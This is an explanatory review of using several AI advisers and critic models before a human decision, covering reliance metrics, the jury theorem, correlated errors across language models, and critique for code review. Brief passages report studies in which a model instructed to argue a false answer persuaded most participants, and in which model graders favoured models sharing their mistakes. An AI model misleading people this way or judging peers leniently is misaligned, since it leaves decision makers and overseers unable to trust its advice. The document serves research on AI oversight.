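# Several AI advisers before one human decision: how competing recommendations and critiques are produced, filtered and judged

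## What the arrangement is and how its success is measured

In AI-assisted decision making, one model usually makes a recommendation and one person accepts or rejects it. In a different arrangement, the same person hears from several models. Models that propose or defend an option are advisers, and a model whose only task is to find faults in a proposal is a critic. Advisers or critics that work on the same question form a panel. The decision maker is the person who makes the final choice and is responsible for it. Simple versions of this arrangement are already on sale. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) mentions workspaces in which a user sends one prompt to several language models and compares the answers side by side.

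The case for more than one adviser starts from people's difficulty in judging, without feedback, whether a single adviser is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the early conversations, some participants got a helpful model that was always right, and others got an unhelpful one that was always wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

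True claims had little advantage over false ones. In the first of the four experiments, the model always opposed the participant's own answer on the last question. It persuaded participants 82% of the time with false claims and 76% with true ones, a gap that could easily be chance. It persuaded 96% of the 24 people whose model had been right four times in a row and then argued for a falsehood. These conditions were harsh, since the last question was deliberately one on which the participant felt unsure, and few real assistants are told to mislead. But the lack of feedback is normal, since a hospital that buys the wrong equipment, for example, may not find out for two years, if it ever does.

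Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, partly blames the format of the advice. He imagines two friends, Bluster, who always says what the right decision is and then justifies it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Most decision-support tools behave like Bluster. They focus the person's attention on one answer, and a person who doubts that answer gets no help in judging the others. Miller proposes that tools give evidence on each option, often without a recommendation. A panel of advisers is another way to give the decision maker something to compare a recommendation with, though experiments have to test whether people use it well.

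### From proposal to decision

Take a hospital that must choose between three suppliers of infusion pumps, the devices that feed drugs into a vein at a set rate.

Three advisers read the bids and *propose* a supplier. Two recommend supplier A, which is cheapest, and the other recommends supplier B, whose pumps the nurses already know. Critics then *criticise* the proposals, each through a lens, the single concern it must examine. The cost critic notices that A's price leaves out the disposable tubing, which only A sells. The safety critic finds an old recall of B's alarm unit. Next the advisers *exchange* arguments. They read the objections and each other's reasons, and reply or change their recommendation. One of the advisers defending A suggests that the hospital negotiate a cap on the tubing price.

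A person or a rule must then *select* which options go forward. The two proposals for A are merged and supplier C is dropped because no adviser defended it, leaving two options. Some systems use synthesis instead: one model merges the advisers' answers into a single text, so the decision maker is again reading one fluent recommendation. Another rule determines whether to *escalate* the case to a person. A repeat order of bandages might be approved without human review if every adviser agrees and no critic objects. The pump order goes to the head of procurement because the advisers disagreed. The system must *show* her the options in some order and form, and it may include or omit the number of advisers on each side and the tubing objection. She *decides* on B and signs.

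Few systems have all seven stages, and some run them in another order. A loss at an early stage is hard to repair later. If C was the best supplier, no argument between A and B will restore it as an option. An experiment that gives participants a fixed pair of options tests only the end of the process, so it cannot detect such a loss.

### Critics, rival advisers and assigned opponents

Three designs are easy to confuse, because in all of them one model contradicts another in front of a person.

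With critics, the decision-maker sees one proposal and a list of its faults. The head of procurement reads "buy from A" and three objections. She learns what is wrong with A but not whether B is better, and the critic has not committed to an alternative.

Rival advisers each recommend whatever they find best, so they may well agree. Their agreement is informative only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes on the same cases. Tsuchiya and Baba used this design. Participants saw each AI's prediction and reasons in turn, and the AIs never responded to one another.

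Advisers with assigned sides always disagree, because one is told to argue for A and the other for B, whatever the bids contain. Their disagreement therefore does not show that the question is hard, whereas a split among rival advisers might. Assigning sides also requires an earlier stage to narrow the options to two. But the decision maker gets a real defence of both options and a reply to each attack, which neither of the other designs guarantees.

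### Two origins

Structured disagreement before a decision is older than AI advisers. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) argued that a corporate planning method should expose the assumptions under a plan, so that management can reconsider them, and suggest better ones. He thought existing techniques often did neither, and proposed a procedure that sets opposed positions against each other. He tried it on the strategic planning of a company called RMK Abrasives and reported that it exposed assumptions, which is a more modest result than better plans. *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* later expressed mathematically the principle that one understands an issue only by witnessing the strongest possible debate about it, and *Assumptional Analysis* made the approach more systematic.

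Debate between AI systems was proposed to address a different problem, which is how people can train a system whose answers they cannot check. In the game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that the idea began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones. Debate was proposed as a training method, so once the agents have learned to play well, they need only state their answers when someone uses the system. Showing a live debate to a person making a decision is a different use of the idea, and what Irving and colleagues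 hoped for from well-trained agents does not necessarily apply to ordinary models instructed to take sides.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on AI advice follow the judge-advisor design, in which the "judge" is the decision maker. Researchers adopted the design from the study of human advice, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). In one of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, for example, a participant reads a short profile of a person (age, education, occupation and so on), predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and gives a confidence rating. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation. If there are several AIs, their predictions appear one after another. The participant then answers again and can keep or change the first answer. Each participant does this 50 times.

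Only an answer given before the advice can show whether someone who ends up with the AI's answer followed the AI or had thought the same all along. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step format in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. However, Miller reports experiments in which strategies such as making people commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation slightly reduced their tendency to follow bad advice. Studies that use this format may therefore underestimate how readily people follow AI in ordinary use, where the advice often comes first.

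Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong; under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. For a question with two possible answers, the cases are these:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance |
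| same as the advice | right or wrong | unchanged | no reliance can be inferred |

Researchers disagree about the last row. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, considers only the advice and the final answer. By this method, a person who was wrong, saw equally wrong advice and stayed wrong has over-relied. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter view that such a case shows nothing about reliance, which seems right, since the advice changed nothing. So two studies can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour, and the gap grows when people and models tend to make the same mistakes.

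The stricter approach yields two numbers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. The two need to be read together, because somebody who follows every recommendation scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants who had a single adviser scored 0.59 on AI reliance and 0.49 on self-reliance in the income task. When the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, they scored 0.36 and 0.73, rejecting a larger share of both the bad advice and the good. In the cases where they and the AI had first disagreed, they were right about half the time on both tasks, so there is little sign that they were better at telling good advice from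 bad on the second task.

The measures are harder to interpret with several advisers, because there is no longer one piece of advice to follow or reject. Tsuchiya and Baba treat the panel's majority as the advice. If two AIs are wrong, one is right, and the person keeps a right answer, the case counts as self-reliance, even if the dissenting AI kept the person from switching. Written advice is also hard to score as simply accepted or rejected, because the head of procurement may adopt half of an adviser's argument and discard the rest.

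### Better than what?

Reliance measures describe how people treat advice. Whether the decisions improve is a separate matter, and a claim of improvement may rest on any of four comparisons:

1. The person alone. Doing better than this shows that the advice is worth having.
2. The person with one adviser. This is the test of whether the additional advisers earn the time it takes to read them.
3. The AI alone. If the AI does better without the person, the person's involvement is costing accuracy.
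4. A plain vote of the AIs, which counts their answers and takes the majority. A panel can pass the other three tests and still lose to this one.

Whether a combination of human and AI counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They distinguish augmentation, where person and AI together beat the person alone, from synergy, where they beat whichever of the two does better alone. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above the person alone and 0.23 below the better of the two. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and much larger successor, finds the same pattern, at 0.53 above and 0.35 below. Synergy is the more demanding test, but far fewer results measure it. Only 171 of the results in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI working alone,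 while 1,955 compared the combination with the person alone.

In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The combination was therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so its measured success depends on the baseline. When the same experimenters used the same set-up with photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to overrule it. Their pooled results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Combinations did better than the stronger party alone when that party was the person, and worse when it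 was the AI.

Tsuchiya and Baba's dating task provides comparisons for a panel that are missing from the hotel reviews. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. The median participant was right 64% of the time with one AI adviser and 68% with three, a statistically significant gain. But the experimenters had picked AIs that were each right in exactly 70% of the test cases, so copying any one of them throughout would have beaten the median participant who consulted all three. A majority vote of three such advisers would be right in 78.4% of cases (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) if their errors were fully independent and in 70% if they always erred together, both higher than the participants' 68%. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research on human advice in which people preferred to pick among opinions and rarely did better than a simple average.

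The AI alone or the vote is not always the right standard. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out leaving a decision to the machine, and then the person alone is a legitimate baseline. Even so, the person with one adviser remains an option in most such cases, and it is cheaper than a panel. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a ceiling to these baselines, which is the score that would result from combining the person's own predictions and the AI's recommendations in the best possible way. An experimenter can use it to see how much improvement was available. All of these measures need a known right answer, and a vote also needs answers that someone can count, conditions that the income-bracket and speed-dating tasks meet. The hospital's choice of pumps may meet neither, since the advisers can propose different contract terms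 with the same supplier, and the hospital will never see how the pumps it turned down would have performed on its wards.

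## Making advisers differ, and the limit set by shared errors

If the three advisers on the speed-dating task had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been more accurate than any one of them. The gain follows from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Take an odd number n of advisers and a question with two possible answers, and let each adviser be right with probability p. The majority is right when more than half of the advisers are, so its accuracy is the sum of the following term for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n:

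C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of advisers that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which ones. If each adviser has an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three advisers, 84% with five and 87% with seven, and this rate approaches 100% as the panel grows. The vote fails only when more than half of the panel gets the same question wrong.

The theorem assumes competence and independence. Competence means that p is above one half. If each adviser is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time in a panel of three and 29% in a panel of seven. A good average doesn't guarantee competence on every question. A model that gets 70% on a test may be right less than half the time on the hard questions, and adding more advisers like it makes a wrong majority more likely on those questions. Independence means that one adviser's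 mistake on a question doesn't make another adviser more likely to be wrong on it.

### When a correct panel looks divided

A larger panel is also more likely to disagree. The advisers are unanimous only if all are right, which has probability pⁿ, or all are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one dissenter is therefore 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare this growth in disagreement with the growth in accuracy. They reserve the term "visible dissent" for a stricter event, at least two votes on each side, because a lone dissenter may reflect nothing more than one adviser's slip. For advisers with an accuracy of 0.7, the figures are:

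| Advisers | Majority is right | At least one dissenter | At least two votes on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 63% | 0% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% | 44% |
| 7 | 87% | 92% | 67% |

With seven advisers, it is already more likely that at least one will dissent than that the majority will be right. Under the stricter definition of disagreement, disagreement becomes more likely than a correct majority at 14 advisers, or at six if each adviser is right only 60% of the time. This never happens if each adviser is right at least 80% of the time.

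The boundary lies at 0.8 because, in a large panel, that is where the chance of a wrong majority and the chance of unanimity shrink at the same rate as advisers are added. Each additional adviser multiplies the first by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the second by roughly p, and these factors are equal when 4(1 − p) = p. At 0.7 the factors are 0.92 and 0.70, so unanimity becomes rare much faster than wrong majorities do. At 0.9 they are 0.60 and 0.90, so wrong majorities become rare faster.

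A panel can be divided and still be right, so the boundary does not mark the point at which panels start to fail. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in 61% of cases, but the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases.

The size of the majority is still informative. Under the theorem's assumptions, the odds that the majority is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its margin in votes. With advisers at 0.7, a 3–0 vote is right 93% of the time, but a 2–1 vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, the majority of 14 such advisers is right 94% of the time on average, but 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. A decision maker is therefore right to trust a narrow majority less, although how people actually react to visible dissent is a question for experiments.

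### Counting advisers that err together

Real advisers are not independent, and a simple formula shows how much this costs. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two advisers, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of advisers that are right as p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m independent advisers, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers:

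m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. Five advisers with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent advisers. Adding more helps very little, because the equivalent number, m, can never exceed 1/r, where r is the error correlation. That limit is 2 here.

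The effective number measures the precision of the panel's average, not the accuracy of its vote, and it can hide the worst case, in which every adviser is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models studied failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of language models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.6%. Because 17 cases are few, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

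### How alike the errors are

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. In a third test, closer to a real decision, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also highly correlated.

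More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for common developers and similar sizes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They took the observed agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divided by the largest excess possible. A score of 0 means that the two models agree no more than independent models would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The models' mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. They also found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, which is a reason for caution about letting one model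 judge a panel of advisers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number of independent judges in a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors, their majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

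The "right" answer here was the most common answer among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number rose only to 2.7 on the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, and it was 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers. Kohli's judges were models from 2024 and 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test, found an even stronger tendency to make the same mistake. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

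A vote among advisers corrects few errors when the advisers make the same ones. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 possible panels of three from 30 models and compared each panel's vote with its best member. The vote beat the best member in 10% of panels. This comparison favors the best member, because someone assembling a panel may not know which member that is. When Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the vote won in 19% of panels.

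Yet in every panel, some member was right on questions that the best one got wrong, though this helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. The same was true in the Colombian law test, where 15 models voting together scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That last figure is less impressive than it seems, because on a four-option test, 15 advisers guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

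Weak members also make a vote less accurate, so the poor results don't come from shared errors alone. Kohli's simulation separates the two causes, because the simulated judges were individually no better than the real ones and still reached 94%. Giving less weight to advisers that duplicate each other can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), a panel of three judges was more accurate with such weights than with a plain majority vote. Kohli's correlation-based weights, however, helped on one data set and hurt on another.

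### Similar ideas on open questions

Many decisions have no known correct answer, and for these the worry is that every adviser will propose the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

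These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different ideas would look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request scored above 0.8, because they addressed the same request in a similar style. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Neither team collected answers from people for comparison, so we don't know how much of that sameness is peculiar to AI. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference, randomly paired answers to different requests, is not a matched baseline.

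Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and rarer images included a candle, a glacier and a calligrapher. So the answers did not fall into two groups as described, though they did concentrate on one favourite. The rarer images are encouraging for someone who wants a range of proposals, because they show that the models can produce unusual options. The difficulty is getting them to do so more often.

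### Ways of making advisers differ

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each agent could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. Eighteen chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". According to Anthropic, this happens because agents differ only in their context, the software around the model, and the model itself. If all three are the same, a panel of 30 advisers may provide little more than one opinion.

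The easiest way to get several answers is to ask one model several times, with some randomness in how it writes. Sasahara and colleagues point out that such samples are independent on any given question, so the jury formula holds exactly. Here p is the model's chance of answering that question correctly, so voting removes occasional slips but not misconceptions. If the model is right in three attempts out of ten, a vote over a hundred attempts is almost certain to be wrong.

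Changing the prompt does no better. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and raised the randomness, but the models still made much the same errors, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Using **other developers' models** changes some of the errors, but fewer than you might expect from the different brand names. In the larger data set that Kim and colleagues used, a shared developer raised the already high rate of agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture raised it by about 8. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Taking only the best model from each of the seven developers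 reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same hard cases.

Choosing models by a diversity score can also backfire. Donghwan Kim found that one such score, the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong, was almost a perfect measure of low accuracy, so a buyer who maximised it would mostly collect weak advisers. After he allowed for accuracy, the most dependable signal was how often two models were wrong on the same question. If the hospital has enough past purchases with known outcomes, it could use them to measure this before paying for a third adviser.

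Giving advisers **different evidence** addresses the errors more directly. Three advisers reading the same bids will all miss the price of the tubing if the bids leave it out. If one adviser gets maintenance records from another hospital and a second gets the nurses' incident reports, each may notice something the others can't see. The correlation studies don't test this remedy, since they gave every model the same questions.

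Anthropic's search for security flaws in software offers indirect support, since where an agent looked clearly affected what it found. Agents that were each assigned part of the code found 21 flaws, and a group free to look anywhere found 266. Only 12 flaws were on both lists, although all the agents ran on the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. The second group had about four times the computing budget, so the totals aren't comparable, but it still missed nine of the 21 flaws that the first group found.

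When the evidence is divided among advisers, each one knows less and may be less accurate alone. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. Three advisers that are each right 80% of the time but always err together are still right 80% of the time as a group, and it takes five of the independent advisers to do better. The advisers must also combine their separate facts, which most groups of agents failed to do in another of Anthropic's experiments.

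**Assigned roles** are popular because they need only one model and a few lines of instructions. Advisers told to answer as a nurse, an accountant and an engineer may well raise different considerations and recommend different pumps. It is less clear whether they make different mistakes. Kohli mentions personas as a change that could in principle alter the correlation between errors, but did not test them. All three roles use the same model, so if it misreads a clause in the contract, it will probably do so in every role. In Anthropic's game-building experiments, prompts that assigned teams or appointed a chief executive made little difference to the results, though those roles assigned different tasks rather than different viewpoints.

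**Listing the options first** is the most effective of these methods at producing varied proposals. In *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model first names the decisions that will shape its answer. For the pumps, these might be whether to buy or lease, whether to use one supplier or two, and how long the contract should run. The model lists plausible options for the first decision, and a random number generator outside the model picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision given that pick, and so on, before writing a complete proposal. A lease leads to different later choices from a purchase, so the variety builds up at each step. Because the generator supplies the randomness, the model only has to list distinct options, which capable models do well.

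Geng and colleagues measured variety with a score that roughly counts the distinct answers in a set, and they excluded answers that fell below 95% of the model's usual quality. With 256 answers per request from Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat, the method scored 7.1 times as high as plain repeated sampling. About 55 of its answers scored as high as 256 answers from asking the model for lists of different responses. Randomly assigned personas did worse than those lists. A hospital that wants more options could therefore start with a simple list, by asking one adviser for ten different proposals in a single reply.

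None of these tasks had a single right answer, so the results measure variety and don't show whether the method changes errors. Picking at random suits a search for options, where the only harm from an odd proposal is the time spent rejecting it. On a question of fact, such as whether a pump is compatible with the hospital's existing tubing, picking at random among plausible answers would make the advisers disagree more and be right less often.

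## Critics that look for faults in a recommendation

A decision maker with several proposals still needs to know which are unsound. Finding their faults is the critic's job, and it is often easier than the adviser's, since a critic can object to supplier A without knowing which pump the hospital should buy. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) make the same point about software, where writing a correct change often takes a broad search but showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks.

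Most of the recent evidence about critics also comes from software. In code review, someone examines a proposed change to a program before it is added to the shared code, and companies now give models much of this work. Code is useful for studying critics because people can check many objections by running the program.

### The critique pass

The critic starts with the proposal and its evidence, which for the pumps means the recommendation to buy from A, the three bids, the draft contract and the nurses' requirements. A critic that reads only the recommendation has little to check it against. Trębacz and colleagues found that a critic that could read the whole code base and run the code caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

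Each critic then examines the proposal for one kind of problem. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system with up to seven critics, which cover areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each critic is told what to look for and what to ignore. The security critic, for instance, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers the list of things to ignore the more valuable part, because without it developers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to disregard them all.

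A coordinating model next merges the findings. If one critic reports the tubing as a hidden cost and another as a supply risk, the decision maker needs to read about it only once. A separate run of a model then checks each finding against the evidence. In the product described in Anthropic's *Code Review*, this step tests whether the code behaves as reported. For the pumps, the checker would open A's bid and look for a tubing price.

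The decision maker receives the proposal along with the surviving findings, most serious first. Anthropic's product neither approves nor blocks a change, but Cloudflare's can block one unless a person overrides the block.

Some designs send the criticism back to the author instead. *Multi-Agent System for Cognitive Work Automation Using an Adversarial Review Panel* (Kayande and Hartney, 2026), a technical disclosure from Google, describes a panel of critics with different personas. Their feedback can be used to revise a draft automatically, and a person does the final validation. The abstract gives no measurements. The person gets a cleaner draft but may never learn what the critics objected to. If A is cheap only because of a negotiated cap on the tubing price, the head of procurement needs to know that before she signs.

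Automatic revision can also do harm. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a test in which one agent wrote code, a second criticised it and a third corrected it. The critic raised legitimate issues, yet the average score did not change significantly. When a weaker model made the corrections, it sometimes changed more than the critic had asked for and damaged correct code.

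### Missed faults and false alarms

Suppose five critics each catch 40% of serious faults and wrongly object to 5% of sound proposals, and their errors are independent. If the hospital holds up a purchase whenever any critic objects, a serious fault gets through only when all five miss it. That happens in 0.6⁵, or 8%, of cases, so the panel catches 92% of serious faults. All five raise no objection to a sound proposal in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of cases, so the panel wrongly holds up 23% of sound proposals.

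Alternatively, the hospital could require two critics to agree. Cases with exactly one objection then no longer count. They make up 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 26%, of faulty proposals and 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20%, of sound ones. That leaves a panel that catches 66% of faults and wrongly objects to 2% of sound proposals. If 20 of the hospital's next 100 proposals are faulty, it can expect these results:

| Rule | Faulty proposals caught, of 20 | Sound proposals wrongly held up, of 80 | Share of alarms that are right |
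|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Any of five objects | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Two of five must agree | 13 | 2 | 88% |

The any-objection rule catches five more faulty purchases than the two-must-agree rule but raises 16 more false alarms. Whether it is the better rule depends on how much a bad purchase costs, how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm, and how common faults are. If only five proposals in 100 are faulty, fewer than one in five of the any-objection panel's alarms will be for faulty proposals.

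These figures change if the critics share errors, as models tend to do. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each critic catches 75% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each critic still catches 40% overall, but the any-objection panel now catches 61% of faults instead of 92%, because when one critic misses a fault, the others probably miss it too. The share caught under the two-must-agree rule falls from 66% to 50%.

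Shared errors also make requiring agreement less effective at preventing false alarms. Suppose one sound proposal in ten contains an odd but harmless clause that each critic objects to 41% of the time, and each critic objects to 1% of the other sound proposals. The two-must-agree rule then wrongly flags 7% of sound proposals instead of 2%. If all five critics always err together, both rules give the same 40% and 5% as a single critic.

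A real panel can raise far more false alarms. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports that a combination of code-checking agents caught 76% of the faulty programs in a set of 99 samples but flagged half of the correct ones. The agents examined the code without running it, and all attempts to lower the false-alarm rate below 50% without running tests failed.

Agreement is a sensible filter when all the critics do the same job. *The Star Chamber*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a tool that sends the same code to models from several developers and sorts the findings into those raised by all the models, by at least two, or by only one. Its author thinks that findings raised by every model are almost always worth fixing, but that a finding raised by only one is sometimes the most valuable. The post gives no error rates.

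Requiring critics to agree works badly when they look for different kinds of faults. Only the safety critic looks for recalls, so a rule that needs two objections would discard its finding about the old recall of B's alarm unit. For such a panel, it works better to check each finding. Suppose a checker upholds 90% of the real faults and 20% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the critics'. Adding this checker to the any-objection rule in the first example gives a panel that catches 83% of faults and wrongly objects to 5% of sound proposals. A checker that shares the critics' misconceptions will do worse.

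Trębacz and colleagues propose a test for whether a single finding is worth showing. They want this quantity to be as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the tubing objection would save the hospital $20,000 if right, takes $60 of staff time to check, and causes a delay worth $200 if wrong. It is worth showing even if it has only a 2% chance of being right. An objection to a misspelt name isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it costs more than the $50 it would save. OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it believed people stop using a critic that raises too many false alarms.

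### Training critics on planted faults

Critics began as a way to help people grade the output of models in training. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique corrected the setting to a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than people who didn't, and 50% more of the intended faults in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

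The models learned three separate tasks: judging whether an answer had a fault, stating a fault, and judging whether a stated fault was valid. The separation was useful because a model asked to state a fault had to produce one even when the answer was perfect. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between detecting a faulty answer and explaining what was wrong with it. The models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, so a critic's failure to report a fault is only weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

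In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug, so that raters could check whether a critique had found it. The researchers used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

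The critics also invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The choice between the two voting rules involves the same tradeoff, but here it occurs within a single critic. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the tradeoff by generating many critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length.

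Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques written by people working alone.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not involving code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, but critics are meant to pick out doubtful answers.

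### Newer evidence from code review

Adding critics does not always help. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 105 programming problems. Working alone, it solved 77%. It also solved 77% when it criticised and revised its own code, and when a separate run acted as critic. It solved 75% with two critics whose findings were pooled, and 82% with three critics and a model that consolidated their reviews. It did best, at 87%, when a second critic audited the first critic's review before the model revised its code. The top two designs differ by only about five problems, so their order could be due to chance.

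But the audited review did worst when Qiu and Gill measured the reviews themselves. They scored each method on 100 real code changes by how well its comments matched those of human reviewers. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the critic's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the critic found. A single critic scored 0.495 and the audited one 0.457.

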